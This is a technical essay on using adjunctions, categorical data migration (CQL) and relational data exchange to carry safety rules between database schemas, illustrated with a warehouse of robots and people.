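An adjunction between ordered sets is called a *Galois connection*. Fong and Spivak mention that such connections help carry program analyses from one model of a computer's states to another. The best-known use is *abstract interpretation*, which Patrick and Radhia Cousot introduced in 1977. It checks a program by tracking coarse descriptions of its states, because there are usually too many detailed states to list.

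The two adjunctions explain why this kind of check works and what the coarse safety rule should be. Let R be the set of detailed states a system can reach.

1. The analysis computes a set N of coarse states that includes lenient(R). It may include extra states.
2. By the first adjunction, R ⊆ g⁻¹(N).
3. The analyst checks that N ⊆ strict(P).
4. By the second adjunction, g⁻¹(N) ⊆ P.
5. So R ⊆ P, and every state that the system can reach is safe.

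A sound check therefore uses the lenient version to describe what may happen and the strict version to describe what the rule allows. If a controller keeps the battery room in bands 0 and 1, the analysis can return N = {A}, and the check succeeds. If the room sometimes reaches band 2, N must contain B, and the check fails even though the system is safe. If the analyst compared N with lenient(P) instead, the check would succeed, but it would also succeed for a controller that lets the room reach band 3.

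N is large enough if the coarse model is a sound abstraction in the sense of Dalrymple and colleagues. Checking N also requires a coarse safety rule, which the strict version supplies.

The guarantee applies only to the system that the detailed model describes. If N is {A, fault}, the check succeeds with strict(P), and the proof is correct for the old thermometer but establishes nothing about the real room during a sensor fault. With the repaired safe set {A}, the check fails, and the analyst has to look at the fault.

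### From states to rows

So far, the predicates have classified whole states. A manager may also want to label individual rows, for example to record which robots are fit for use. The right kind of predicate for this is a *subinstance*. It selects rows from each table, and if it contains a row, it also contains every row that row's columns point to. For example, if it contains r1, and r1 stands at c1, it must also contain c1.

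Without this condition, the selected rows would not form an instance. The selection could contain r1 but not c1, and then the entry in r1's "at" column would point to a missing row. The migrations apply only to instances, so they could not carry such a selection.

Let F: S → T be the schema mapping from the old schema to the new one, and let J be an instance of T. Δ takes each subinstance Q of J to a subinstance ΔQ of ΔJ, whose rows in table s are the rows that Q has in table F(s). This operation on subinstances has a left and a right adjoint. For a subinstance P of ΔJ, their rows in a new table t are:

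- lenient(P): the rows y of J in t such that y = h(x) for some old table s, some arrow h: F(s) → t and some row x that P has in s
- strict(P): the rows y of J in t such that, for every old table s and every arrow h: t → F(s), the row h(y) is one that P has in s

As with Σ and Π, the lenient version uses the arrows into t and the strict version uses the arrows out of t. The proof for the strict version has three steps:

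1. It is a subinstance. If y passes the test and a column m leads from t to t′, every arrow out of t′ composes with m to give an arrow out of t. So m(y) passes too.
2. Applying Δ to it gives a subinstance contained in P. To see this, take h to be the identity on F(s).
3. It is the largest such subinstance. If ΔQ ⊆ P and Q contains y, then Q also contains h(y) for every arrow h: t → F(s). Since ΔQ ⊆ P, h(y) is a row that P has in s, so y passes the test.

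The proof for the lenient version is similar and shows that it is the smallest Q with P ⊆ ΔQ.

### Merging two tables

Suppose the safety office and the maintenance team each keep a table of the same three robots, and each marks the robots that it has cleared for use. The manager merges the two tables into one. The only arrow in the new schema is the identity on the new table, so the formulas reduce to union and intersection:

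| Robot | Safety office | Maintenance | Lenient (union) | Strict (intersection) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| r1 | cleared | not cleared | cleared | not cleared |
| r2 | cleared | cleared | cleared | cleared |
| r3 | not cleared | cleared | cleared | not cleared |

For clearances, the manager presumably wants the strict version, which requires both approvals for a robot. If the tables instead marked robots that need repair, the lenient version would be more cautious.

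Σ pools the tables into six rows without making this choice. Each row can keep its own label, so r1 appears once as cleared and once as not cleared. These labels conflict when someone merges the duplicate rows. The merge is a homomorphism between two instances of the same schema, and taking preimages along it also has two adjoints on subinstances. The instances of any schema form a kind of category called a *topos*, and the textbook chapter *Adjointness and Quantifiers* constructs both adjoints in any topos.

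If a column connects the two tables, closure restricts the labels. When Cell and Zone both become Place, the column "in" becomes an identity, so every row labelled in Cell must also be labelled in Zone. The union of the two labels is then the Zone label, and their intersection is the Cell label.

New tables bring back vacuous safety. The added table Battery has no arrow to an old table, so the strict version labels every battery safe, even one in a dangerous robot. The lenient version labels a battery safe if at least one safe robot uses it.

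The manager probably wants a battery to count as safe only if every robot that uses it is safe. No subinstance can express this when a safe robot and an unsafe robot share a battery, because the safe robot would be in the subinstance but its battery would not.

Labelling hazards solves this problem. The lenient version marks a battery as hazardous if any hazardous robot uses it, and the unmarked batteries are the ones the manager wants. However, closure also marks the cell and zone of each hazardous robot, unless the manager first drops those columns.

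### Why Δ may not preserve "not"

For plain sets, we can switch between safe states and hazards by taking complements, but the complement of a subinstance may not be a subinstance. Suppose a schema has two tables, Robot and Cell, and one column at: Robot → Cell. Let J contain one robot r at one cell c. There is oil on the floor of c, so the hazard label Q contains c but not r. Q is a subinstance because Cell has no columns. Its complement contains only r, and is not a subinstance because r's column points to the missing row c.

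The usual replacement for the complement is ¬Q, the largest subinstance that shares no rows with Q. A row belongs to ¬Q if no path from it, including the path of length zero, leads into Q. In the example, ¬Q is empty because c is in Q and r points to c.

The manager now drops the table Cell, using Δ along the inclusion of the single table Robot.

- If we negate first and then migrate, we get the empty set, so r is not clear of hazards.
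- If we migrate first, Q becomes empty. Its negation contains r, so r is clear of hazards, even though it is standing in oil.

Lawvere observed that substitution usually does not commute with implication, and "not Q" is the implication "if Q, then false".

The inclusion Δ(¬Q) ⊆ ¬(ΔQ) always holds. Q and ¬Q have no rows in common, so ΔQ and Δ(¬Q) have none in common either, and ¬(ΔQ) is the largest subinstance that shares no rows with ΔQ. Negating after the migration can therefore err only by adding rows to those that count as clear of hazards. The manager should compute the negation while all the relevant tables are still present.

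The two orders do agree if F is a discrete op-fibration, such as the mapping that sends Arm and Cart to Robot. Every arrow out of F(s) then has a counterpart out of s, so the migration keeps every path that the negation depends on.

This is consistent with the satisfaction condition, under which Δ preserves first-order sentences that contain "not". In first-order logic, whether "r does not have the label" holds depends only on r's own table. Whether r belongs to ¬Q also depends on the tables that r's columns lead to, and dropping Cell removes one of them.

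One could instead keep hazardous cells and all other cells in two separate tables, but Spivak notes that lifting constraints cannot require one set of rows to be the complement of another. Certain sketches can require this, but sketches support fewer of the migrations.

### Do two routes through a version history agree?

When one merge follows another, translating a rule through each merge in turn gives the same result as translating it once through the combined merge. This holds for both the strict and lenient versions, because taking preimages in two steps is the same as taking them in one, and adjoints are unique.

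It does not hold for the repaired version. Suppose a later display merges A and "fault" into a single green light.

- In two steps, the first repaired translation gives {A}. The second rejects the green light because its fibre contains "fault", which is not in {A}.
- In one step from the old bands, the fibre of the green light is {0, 1}. It is nonempty and safe, so the repaired version accepts the green light.

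The one-step translation is wrong in practice because the light is also green when the sensor has failed. The old bands don't include the fault reading, which was added and then removed between the two versions. The version history therefore has to record whether each new state is safe when that state first appears.

A history can also branch. Suppose one branch merges the temperature bands, while another adapts the monitoring software to a refrigerated room that never gets warmer than band 2. In that room, the new thermometer can report A or B. (We leave sensor faults aside here.) There are two ways to get the safety rule for the new thermometer in the refrigerated room:

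| Route | After the first step | Safe readings in the refrigerated room |
|---|---|---|
| Merge the bands, then restrict to the room | A | A |
| Restrict to the room, then merge the bands | 0, 1, 2 | A, B |

The *Beck–Chevalley condition* requires two such routes to agree for every predicate. Here they disagree about B. The first route rejects B because it could mean band 3, while the second accepts it because this room never reaches band 3. If the refrigeration fails, the second route's rule becomes dangerous. So a disagreement can reveal an assumption made on only one branch, even when the calculation is correct.

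For sets, the condition holds if the four sets form a *pullback*. In the example, the refrigerated room would need one old state for each pair of an old band and a reading in the room that agree after merging. There are four such pairs, (0, A), (1, A), (2, B) and (3, B), but the room has only three old states. The strict version is always at least as cautious along the first route as along the second, because restricting first can only remove old states from a fibre.

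In logic, the Beck–Chevalley condition ensures that substitution and quantification can happen in either order. The entry *first-order hyperdoctrine* on nLab, a category theory wiki, requires the condition only for certain pullbacks that involve dropping a variable. Abbadini and Guffanti (2026) show in *On the Beck–Chevalley condition* that this doesn't guarantee it for all pullbacks, even in classical logic. They also prove that it holds for all pullbacks when the predicates are the formulas of a first-order theory whose language contains only relations and equality, with one sort of variable or several. Schemas have columns, which are functions, so this second result doesn't directly cover them.

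The condition can fail for schemas and their instances. Melliès and Zeilberger point out that it fails in general for Lawvere's hyperdoctrine of set-valued functors. According to them, Lawvere wrote in 1970 that this failure "should not be taken as indicative of a lack of vitality" and suspected that the usual definition of equality was too naive.

In the schema with Robot and Cell, suppose only cells have a safety label, and the manager wants to derive one for robots. Let cell c be unsafe because of the oil.

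- On the full schema, the strict version follows the column "at" from r to c and labels r unsafe. Dropping Cell afterwards leaves r unsafe.
- If we instead first restrict the label to the tables that the schemas {Cell} and {Robot} have in common, there are none. The strict version then has nothing to check, so it labels r safe.

The second route goes through the pullback of the two one-table schemas, which is empty. The pullback keeps common tables but drops the arrows between different tables.

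Spivak and Wisnesky study the corresponding problem for data. Every square of schema mappings has a homomorphism that compares the two routes, and they call the square *exact* if this comparison is always an isomorphism. Squares built from a comma category are exact. In the robot example, the comma category has one object for the arrow "at", so it keeps the link between each robot and its cell.

*Foundations of Algebraic Architecture Theory* raises the same question for software design. Suppose one team splits an online shop's order processing and inventory management into separate services and then extracts the operations for cancelling an order, while another team takes the same two steps in reverse. Both designs should satisfy the rule that a completed cancellation leaves no stock reserved. The paper proves that transport and pullback commute for pullback squares that meet its own exactness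 conditions.

Spivak and Wisnesky also prove that pullback squares are exact when Σ is taken along a discrete op-fibration. This applies when one branch of a warehouse schema's history splits Robot into Arm and Cart while another drops the cells. Pooling arms and carts with Σ and then dropping the cells gives the same data, up to isomorphism, as dropping the cells first and then pooling. A rule such as "no robot shares a zone with a person" therefore has the same truth value in either order.

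## What can CQL check, and what does a richer constraint language cost?

A schema mapping must preserve every path equation, and so far we have checked this by hand. CQL (Categorical Query Language), an open-source tool that implements Δ, Σ and Π, checks it automatically. Before moving any data, CQL uses a theorem prover to try to derive each translated equation from the target schema's equations. It accepts the mapping only if the prover can derive all of them.

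How much this helps with a safety rule depends on whether equations can express the rule and on what the migrations do to data that violates it.

### Schemas and instances as lists of equations

*Algebraic Data Integration* describes the design of CQL, then called AQL. The design starts with a *type side*, a fixed collection of data types with functions and equations, such as strings with concatenation or truth values with "and" and "not". A schema adds tables, columns and equations to the type side. An instance adds names for rows and facts about those rows, such as at(r1) = c1. All three are *equational theories*, meaning lists of symbols and equations.

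To display an instance as tables, CQL collects every expression that refers to a row and treats two expressions as the same row if the equations prove them equal. If the manager enters a robot r3 without a cell, the table Cell gets a row called at(r3) and the table Zone gets a row called in(at(r3)). These rows are placeholders, like those Σ creates.

Mappings and homomorphisms must leave the type side unchanged. In the original version of functorial data migration, names were ordinary rows, so replacing Alice with Amy gave an isomorphic table. Such a replacement is harmless for row identifiers but not for names.

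CQL also restricts schemas so that all three migrations exist. A column takes a single row as its input, which rules out a function that returns the distance between two cells. Each equation in a schema may contain only one variable, which must stand for a row. The warehouse rule, as we have written it, has two variables, one for a robot and one for a person.

### A mapping that CQL accepts and one that it rejects

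Suppose the old schema requires every robot to stay in its assigned zone. The new schema has a single table of places, and each robot has a current place and a home. Here are both schemas and a mapping in CQL's syntax, with people left out and the column "in" renamed inZone:

```
typeside Ty = empty

schema Old = literal : Ty {
  entities
    Robot Cell Zone
  foreign_keys
    at : Robot -> Cell
    inZone : Cell -> Zone
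    assigned : Robot -> Zone
  path_equations
    at.inZone = assigned
}

schema New = literal : Ty {
  entities
    Robot Place
  foreign_keys
    at : Robot -> Place
    home : Robot -> Place
}

mapping F = literal : Old -> New {
  entity
    Robot -> Robot
  foreign_keys
    at -> at
    assigned -> at
  entity
    Cell -> Place
  foreign_keys
    inZone -> identity
  entity
    Zone -> Place
}
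```

CQL accepts F because the old equation becomes at = at when inZone becomes the identity. If we change one line to `assigned -> home`, the equation becomes at = home. The new schema doesn't imply this, so CQL rejects the mapping.

The rejection is correct. If a robot is at p1 and its home is p2, Δ would put it outside its assigned zone, and the result would not be an instance of the old schema. But the mapping that CQL accepts is arguably the worse translation. It defines a robot's assigned zone as wherever the robot is, so no robot can break the requirement. To keep the requirement, the manager has to add at = home to the new schema, and CQL will then accept the changed mapping.

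Categorical Databases' *example Tutorial*, on the project's website, has a similar example with numbers. A mapping sends one column of ages to another, and a comment in the code suggests trying "age plus one" instead. No equation in the schemas rules this out, so Δ would add one to every age.

CQL checks queries in the same way. In Categorical Databases' *Compile-time Foreign Key Checking*, a query pairs professors with students, and the target schema requires the professor and student in each pair to belong to the same department. Because of a typo, the query compares the professor's department with itself. CQL rejects the query before reading any data, and the error message names the equation CQL could not prove. For constraints that are equations, this is close to the conflict reports that Ammann wants for Safeguarded AI.

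### Why the prover may not finish

CQL's built-in prover uses *Knuth–Bendix completion*. It turns each equation into a one-way rewriting rule, then adds more rules until every expression reduces to a single *normal form*, regardless of the order in which the rules are applied. Two expressions are then provably equal exactly when they have the same normal form.

For example, suppose robots have team leaders, leaders lead themselves, and everyone in a team has the same assigned zone. The rules are:

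- leader, then leader → leader
- leader, then assigned → assigned
- at, then in → assigned

The path "leader, then at, then in" reduces to "leader, then assigned" and then to "assigned", so the equations prove that a robot's leader is in the robot's assigned zone. The paths "leader, then at" and "at" are different normal forms, so a robot and its leader may be in different cells.

Completion can also run forever. *Informal Data Transformation Considered Harmful* (Daimler and Wisnesky, 2019) points out that checking whether a proposed mapping is a functor is undecidable, meaning that no program can give the right answer in every case. A program that lists the consequences of the target's equations one by one would eventually reach any equation that follows from them, but if an equation does not follow, the search may never end.

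For path equations, this difficulty arises only if columns of the target schema lead from a table back to itself, as "leader" does. The warehouse schema has finitely many paths, so a program can always determine which of them are equal.

Users can also make CQL skip the check for mappings, queries and homomorphisms by turning on a setting described in Categorical Databases' *option dont_validate_unsafe*. The setting is off by default, but anyone relying on a mapping from a version history would want to know whether somebody had turned it on.

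### What "always preserve" covers

Daimler and Wisnesky, both of Conexus AI, which is commercialising CQL, write that migrations in their approach "always preserve data integrity constraints". This is true in the sense that every migration returns an instance of the target schema, which by definition satisfies that schema's equations, but there is more than one way to make data satisfy an equation.

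Suppose the old schema has the column "assigned" but no equation, and the new schema adds the equation "at, then in = assigned". CQL accepts the mapping that sends every table and column to itself, because the old schema has no equations to check. In the old data, r1 is in z1 but its assigned zone is z2. Σ makes the data satisfy the new equation by merging z1 and z2 into one zone. All four cells are now in that zone, which is also r1's assigned zone, so the violation disappears without an error.

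Data values can expose a merge like this. If the zones are named "north" and "south", the merged zone has both names, so "north" = "south" is provable in the new instance. Δ and Π never add equations between data values, but Σ can.

It is also undecidable in general whether an instance implies anything new about the type side. *Algebraic Data Integration* gives a simple partial test. The test takes each equation that gives the value of an unknown and substitutes that value everywhere. The instance passes if every remaining equation follows from the type side alone. Here "north" = "south" remains, so the instance fails. The test rejects every instance that equates two different constants, but it also rejects some consistent instances.

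A manager can therefore guard against unwanted merges by giving every zone, robot and person a distinct name or serial number, but rows without one can still merge silently.

### Stronger constraints cost migrations

Spivak's lifting constraints can require every cell to hold a robot and can forbid two robots from sharing a cell, neither of which path equations can do. Each lifting constraint requires that wherever one arrangement of rows (the condition) occurs, another (the conclusion) also occurs. A map from the condition to the conclusion specifies which row of the conclusion each row of the condition corresponds to.

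- To require a robot in every cell, the condition is a cell and the conclusion is a robot at that cell. This makes the column "at" *surjective*.
- To forbid two robots in one cell, the condition is two robots at the same cell, and the conclusion has only one robot, to which the map sends both. The two must therefore be the same row, which makes "at" *injective*.
- To make a table contain every pair of a robot and a zone exactly once, one constraint requires a row for each pair and another forbids duplicates.

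Spivak proves that lifting constraints can express everything that *limit sketches* can, which are sketches whose extra requirements concern products and similar constructions. Lifting constraints can also express conditions that limit sketches cannot, such as "this table has at most one row" on a schema with a single table. But they can't declare one table to be the union of two others or express complements.

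With a richer constraint language, some migrations may no longer exist. With sketches, only Δ is guaranteed to exist. Two small examples show how Σ and Π can fail. In both, the old schema has the tables Robot and Cell, the column "at" and no constraints. The new schema only adds one constraint, so Δ just drops it.

Suppose the new schema requires every cell to hold a robot, and the old instance I is a single empty cell. Let J be a new instance with two robots in one cell. There is exactly one homomorphism from I to ΔJ, so there would have to be exactly one from ΣI to J. The unit maps I to ΔΣI, so ΣI would need at least one cell and therefore at least one robot. That robot could map to either robot in J, giving at least two homomorphisms, so no instance can serve as ΣI.

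Suppose instead that no two robots may share a cell, and I has two robots in one cell. An instance with one robot in one cell has two homomorphisms to I, so ΠI would need exactly two robots. An instance with a single empty cell has only one, so ΠI would need exactly one cell. The two robots would then share that cell, which the constraint forbids, so Π does not exist here.

| Added constraint | Σ | Π |
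|---|---|---|
| Every cell holds a robot | does not exist in general | removes the empty cells |
| No two robots share a cell | merges robots that share a cell | does not exist in general |

*Algebraic Data Integration* likewise notes that one can add constraints such as injectivity, but that Π is then no longer guaranteed to exist.

The merging in the table is a problem when a constraint is meant as a safety rule. If the constraint is meant to prevent collisions, Σ merges two robots that have collided into one that appears safe. It is better to leave such a rule out of the new schema, migrate the data, and then check the rule on the result.

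### Writing "not" with truth values

Lifting constraints could not express the warehouse rule because the instance with one row in every table satisfies every lifting constraint. This argument no longer holds once the type side contains two different constants, true and false. *Algebraic Data Integration* shows how to put the laws of Boolean algebra into a type side, which is enough to express the warehouse rule.

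Give the table Cell two columns of truth values, hasRobot and hasPerson, and add three equations to the schema:

- for every robot r, hasRobot(r.at) = true
- for every person p, hasPerson(p.at) = true
- for every cell c, (hasRobot(c) and hasPerson(c)) = false

Each equation has only one variable, so CQL allows it. If a robot and a person share a cell, the equations prove that true = false. Otherwise, one can fill in both columns without a contradiction. The safety rule therefore holds exactly when the instance is consistent.

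All three migrations remain available because the schema contains only equations of the permitted kind. The prover can now also help carry the rule to a new schema. Suppose a mapping sends Cell to Place, and the two label columns to matching columns of Place. CQL accepts the mapping only if the new schema's equations imply all three translated equations. Together, these translated equations forbid a robot and a person from sharing a place.

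On the original data, Σ puts r1 and p1 in the same place and makes true = false provable. Π keeps them apart and adds no contradiction. Translating the hazard pattern gave the same results.

Recording false labels can cause an extra false alarm. Suppose the manager records hasRobot = true for c3 and hasRobot = false for c4. Σ merges the two cells, which gives true = false even though no person is nearby. The manager can avoid this by leaving a label blank unless the equations force it to be true.

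But the simple consistency test can reject a safe instance that has blank labels. Such an instance may contain an equation like "(true and x) = false", where x is a blank label. Setting x to false would satisfy the equation, but the type side alone can't prove it, so the instance fails the test. The manager needs a better test, such as one that tries both values for each blank label.

A blank label also does not mean false. *Algebraic Data Integration* notes that instances can contain truth values other than true and false, so software should not conclude that a cell is empty just because no person is recorded there. If true = false is provable in an instance, all its labels are equal, so software must test for consistency before using any of them.

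The encoding works because a single row connects the robot and the person in the hazard pattern, and that row can hold the labels. The encoding cannot express a rule that requires something to exist, such as "some cell holds a fire extinguisher", because an instance with no rows satisfies every equation that a schema can contain.

### How the chase computes Σ

CQL computes Σ with a version of the *chase*, an algorithm from database theory that repairs data until they satisfy a set of constraints. The chase adds a row when a constraint requires one that does not exist, and merges two rows when a constraint, such as one of the equations, requires them to be equal.

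*Fast Left Kan Extensions Using The Chase* (Meyers, Spivak and Wisnesky, 2022) shows how to compute Σ by chasing the old data in a schema that combines the old and new ones. The combined schema has an added column from each old table to the new table that the mapping assigns to it. It also has added equations, which ensure that translating a row and then following a column of the new schema gives the same result as following the corresponding old column and then translating. The chase fills the new tables with exactly the rows of Σ.

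In their example, a university has five faculty members, four students and two teaching assistants. Each assistant is also one of the faculty members and one of the students. The new schema adds a table Person, with a column to it from Faculty and another from Student. An equation requires both routes from an assistant to Person to agree. The chase proceeds as follows:

1. It copies the old rows into the new tables, but leaves the columns blank.
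2. It creates a row for every blank entry. This gives nine persons, one for each faculty member and each student. It also creates two placeholder faculty members and two placeholder students, because the assistants' columns are blank too.
3. The old data already show who the assistants are, so the chase merges the four placeholders with existing rows.
4. The equation on Person then merges two pairs of persons, because each assistant appears once as a faculty member and once as a student. Seven persons remain.

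The chase does not always stop, and whether it will is undecidable in general. But Meyers and colleagues prove that their algorithm stops whenever the result of Σ is finite.

Their proof relies on constraints that require *exactly one* row of some kind, as a column does. For constraints that require *at least one*, a chase that stops still returns an instance with a homomorphism to every other repair of the data, but there may be several homomorphisms to the same repair. With the empty cell, for example, the chase adds a robot that can map to either of the two robots in J. So the chase can return a reasonable repair even where Σ does not exist, but the adjunction no longer singles it out.

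Most database software stops the chase with an error if a constraint equates two different constants. Meyers and colleagues analyse a version of the chase that never fails in this way, because all values can merge. The error is useful in a safety application because it may be the only sign that Σ has merged two different people.

They tested the algorithm on random versions of the university example with up to 12 million rows, using a 2018 MacBook Air with 16 GB of memory. It was about ten times as fast as the earlier algorithms for Σ that they had implemented in CQL, mostly because it processed a whole table at a time instead of individual rows. It processed fewer rows per second as the input grew.

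Meyers and colleagues caution that random data may not resemble data used in practice. The test also used a single small schema with one equation, so we can't infer from it how long the prover would need for a large schema with hundreds of equations.

Categorical Databases' *A principled way to transform data* describes CQL as ready for production use on a single machine with the data in memory. CQL does not store or update data, so the warehouse would have to keep its live records in another system and pass them to CQL for each migration.

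### Two applications

Daimler and Wisnesky describe a project with chemical engineers at Stanford, which Brown, Spivak and Wisnesky published in 2019. The project concerns density functional theory, a method for calculating how electrons behave in materials. Scientists often do not share these calculations because others may misinterpret them. For example, the formation energy of a structure depends on a somewhat arbitrary choice of reference substances, so a value copied without a record of that choice can be misleading.

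The project's solution was a schema for the calculations, with constraints that capture what the original scientists want others to respect. When another group maps the data to its own schema, CQL checks that the mapping preserves those constraints. Meyers and colleagues cite the project as a practical use of CQL with several gigabytes of data. Daimler and Wisnesky do not report how many errors the checks caught. The checks cover only the intentions that somebody wrote down as constraints, so a mapping that adds one to every energy could pass if no constraint involves the energies.

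The other application comes from manufacturing. Wisnesky and colleagues used FQL, CQL's predecessor, to recreate a scenario from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). In the scenario, a database lists what machines can do. One machine, for example, can drill holes as small as half a centimetre in metal. The aim was to add knowledge about materials, so that a search for machines that can drill iron would also find this one.

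They extracted by hand a hierarchy of materials and a list of synonyms from other sources. They then followed the hierarchy up to three levels, joined it with the synonyms, and used the result to extend the machine database. The program had about 2,000 lines, of which 1,800 defined schemas and data. A test query about machining two kinds of stainless steel returned two rows before the extension and many more after it.

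Wisnesky and colleagues concluded that SQL could have done the same work, though with more code. They also found that they could often write a query in FQL's SQL-like notation when they had no idea how to express it with Δ, Σ and Π. Engineers may therefore struggle to choose the right migration for a safety rule. The prover could not catch mistakes in the hand-made synonyms, because an incorrect synonym does not break any equation.

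### Related tools and relational schemas

Researchers who model epidemics and other systems in the programming language Julia use a similar data structure, the *ACSet* (short for "attributed C-set"). It is an instance whose tables can also have columns of ordinary data, such as numbers. Patterson, Lynch and Fairbanks introduced it in *Categorical Data Structures for Technical Computing* (2022) and reported that it was comparable in speed to specialised data structures. The package DataMigrations.jl moves ACSets between schemas and lets users define a new table with a query on the old ones.

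CatColab, a tool from the Topos Institute, lets several people build models together in a web browser. Users choose a kind of model, such as a database schema or a causal loop diagram, and the software offers the parts that kind of model can contain. CatColab is based on *double categories*, which have two kinds of arrow instead of one.

Double categories can also describe databases. In *Representing Knowledge and Querying Data using Double-Functorial Semantics* (2025), Lambert and Patterson use one kind of arrow for functions and the other for relations. A schema can then contain a relation such as "is next to" between cells, so a cell can have any number of neighbours. It can also require one relation to imply another, for example that neighbouring cells are in the same building.

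Relations make many rules easier to write, but implications between them still can't forbid a robot from being next to a person. The instance with one row per table again satisfies all such implications if every relation holds in it. *Algebraic Data Integration* reports that, on finite databases, an earlier relational approach by Patterson is equivalent to adding *embedded dependencies* to CQL's schemas. Embedded dependencies are the database theorists' version of lifting constraints, so they can't express an absence either.

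## How does relational database theory handle the same problem?

A functor determines the new data once the manager has chosen Σ, Π or Δ. In the relational theory of *data exchange*, a mapping is a list of rules that the new database must satisfy, and many databases may satisfy them. A safety rule can then hold in some of these databases and fail in others.

Fagin, Kolaitis and colleagues developed the theory in *Data exchange* (2005) after some of them had helped build Clio, a prototype tool for translating data between schemas. Clio's designers had used intuition to decide which new database to produce, and could find no formal justification for their choices in the literature.

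### Rules that permit many databases

Take again the warehouse that merges camera sightings with floor-sensor readings. This time the sensor reads each robot's name tag, while the camera records only that there was a robot in some cell. The new schema has two tables, RobotAt and PersonAt, and the mapping has three rules:

- If the sensor has read robot r at cell c, RobotAt contains the row (r, c).
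- If the camera has seen a robot at c, RobotAt contains a row (x, c) for some x.
- If person p is at c, PersonAt contains the row (p, c).

The camera has seen robots at c2 and c3, the sensor has read r2 at c3, and p1 is at c2. Any new database that satisfies the rules is a *solution*. Here are three, in which x and y are placeholders:

| Solution | RobotAt | PersonAt |
|---|---|---|
| A | (x, c2), (r2, c3) | (p1, c2) |
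| B | (x, c2), (y, c3), (r2, c3) | (p1, c2) |
| C | (x, c2), (r2, c3), (r5, c4) | (p1, c2) |

Solution C contains a robot, r5, that is not in the old data. The rules allow this because they only require certain rows to be present.

An answer to a query is *certain* if it holds in every solution. "Some robot shares a cell with a person" is certain, because every solution puts p1 and some robot at c2. "No robot is at c4" is true in A and B but false in C, so it is not certain, even though neither the camera nor the sensor has detected anything there.

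### Universal solutions and their likeness to Σ

There are infinitely many solutions, so nobody can check them all. Fagin and colleagues avoid having to do so by using homomorphisms, which may replace a placeholder with any value but must leave known values such as r2 unchanged. A solution is *universal* if it has a homomorphism to every solution. A and B are universal, but C is not, because a homomorphism from C to A would have to keep r5, which A does not contain.

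Since homomorphisms preserve patterns, a pattern that occurs in a universal solution occurs in all solutions. One can therefore find the certain answers to a positive existential query by evaluating it on any universal solution and discarding the answers that contain placeholders. Fagin and colleagues also prove a converse: if a solution gives the right certain answers for every pattern, it is universal.

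This is close to the guarantee for Σ, but the adjunction gives exactly one homomorphism from ΣI for each way of placing the old data in a new instance, whereas a universal solution only requires that at least one exist. Fagin and colleagues note the same difference when they compare universal solutions to initial structures, the algebraic counterpart of ΣI.

As a result, universal solutions can differ by more than the names of their rows. Homomorphisms exist from A to B and from B to A (the one from B to A sends y to r2), but A has two robot rows and B has three. Σ would pool the records as in B.

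A universal solution may also fail to exist. In an example from the paper, every department has a manager, every manager is an employee, and every employee belongs to a department. The chase, which builds universal solutions much as it computes Σ, keeps adding new managers and departments forever. It stops if we add the constraint that managers work in the departments they manage. More generally, if the constraints are *weakly acyclic*, meaning that placeholders cannot keep generating further placeholders in a cycle, the chase either finds a universal solution or shows that no solution exists, in polynomial time.

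### Rules about different robots

Suppose a second safety rule forbids two robots from sharing a cell. The hazard is now a pattern with an inequality, in which robots r and s are in the same cell and r ≠ s. B contains this pattern at c3 and A does not, although both are universal. The method fails here because a homomorphism can send two different rows to the same row, so it need not preserve the inequality.

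For hazards with one inequality, Fagin and colleagues give another method that takes polynomial time if the constraints are weakly acyclic. It adds the safety rule to the constraints and runs the chase again:

1. In B, "robots in the same cell are equal" merges y with r2. Nothing goes wrong, so there is a solution without a collision, and the collision is not certain.
2. If the sensor had read both r1 and r2 at c3, the chase would have to equate two known names. It would fail, and the collision would be certain.

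A first-order query on the universal solution that the chase builds cannot always replace this method, so neither can a basic SQL query. The proof uses large rings, as in the radio network, with two marked values attached either to the same ring or to separate rings. The chase distinguishes the two cases by merging values around a ring until it reaches a second mark or returns to its starting point, which no first-order query can do.

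Computing certain answers becomes coNP-complete for unions of patterns with up to two inequalities each, so no polynomial-time algorithm handles all such queries unless P = NP. The proof encodes a logic puzzle as data. A solution avoids one of the patterns only if every placeholder equals 0 or 1, so choosing such a solution amounts to choosing a truth value for each variable.

Even a limit of two robots per cell has a hazard with three inequalities, because the three robots that violate it must all be different. That rule may still be easy to check for a given mapping, since the theorem concerns the worst case. But a tool that accepts arbitrary safety rules cannot guarantee a quick answer for all of them.

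### When does a missing row count as evidence?

Suppose p1 walks to c4. No record shows a robot there. With p1 at c4, solution A is safe, but solution C is unsafe because it has r5 at c4. So "no robot shares a cell with a person" is not certain.

If the new schema has no constraints of its own, no rule that forbids a pattern can be certain, because adding rows to a solution gives another solution, and one can always add a robot next to p1. Certain answers can therefore show that a hazard is present, but not that a state is safe.

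The same problem occurs in ordinary business data. *Querying Data Exchange Settings Beyond Positive Queries* (Calautti, Greco and colleagues, 2023) describes an old table that marks order 1 as paid and order 2 as unpaid. The new schema lists all orders in one table and paid orders in another. A query for unpaid orders has no certain answers, because a solution may list order 2 as paid. *Answering Non-Monotonic Queries in Relational Data Exchange* (Hernich, 2011) shows that the problem occurs even when the mapping only copies one table.

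The usual remedy is a *closed-world assumption*, under which the new database contains only what the old data and the rules support. "Support" is surprisingly hard to define. In another example from Calautti and colleagues, John lives in Miami and nobody knows where Mary lives. The new schema has a table of pairs who live in the same city. Under an early closed-world proposal, nothing supports listing John with Mary, so it becomes certain that they live in different cities. If a warehouse had a table of robots and people who share a cell, the same reasoning would imply that a person whose location is unknown does not share a cell with any robot.

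Hernich proposes a more cautious definition. For mappings like the warehouse's, it considers solutions from which no row can be removed, and unions of those solutions. With p1 at c4, these may put several robots at c2, because the camera did not identify what it saw, but they never put a robot at c4, so the safety rule is certain. If p1's cell were unknown, some of these solutions would put p1 at c2 with a robot, and the rule would not be certain.

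Under this definition, some simple queries are undecidable. But Hernich's main theorem gives a polynomial-time method for answering *universal queries*, which begin with "for every" and contain no further quantifiers. Every rule that forbids a pattern has this form, including those with inequalities. The theorem applies when each mapping rule is *packed*, meaning any two rows the rule requires share an unknown value. A rule that requires only one row, like all three in the warehouse, is always packed.

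So the warehouse rule is one of the easy cases. "Some cell is empty" is harder because it has a "there is" followed by a "for every", and Hernich proves that such queries can be undecidable even for packed mappings.

The polynomial-time theorem does not cover constraints on the new schema. Calautti and colleagues offer a different definition that does, but computing its certain answers is coNP-complete when the constraints are weakly acyclic and undecidable in general. They also show how to approximate these answers in polynomial time. For a safety rule, these approximations are useful only if their errors are all false alarms.

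### Which constraints survive a view?

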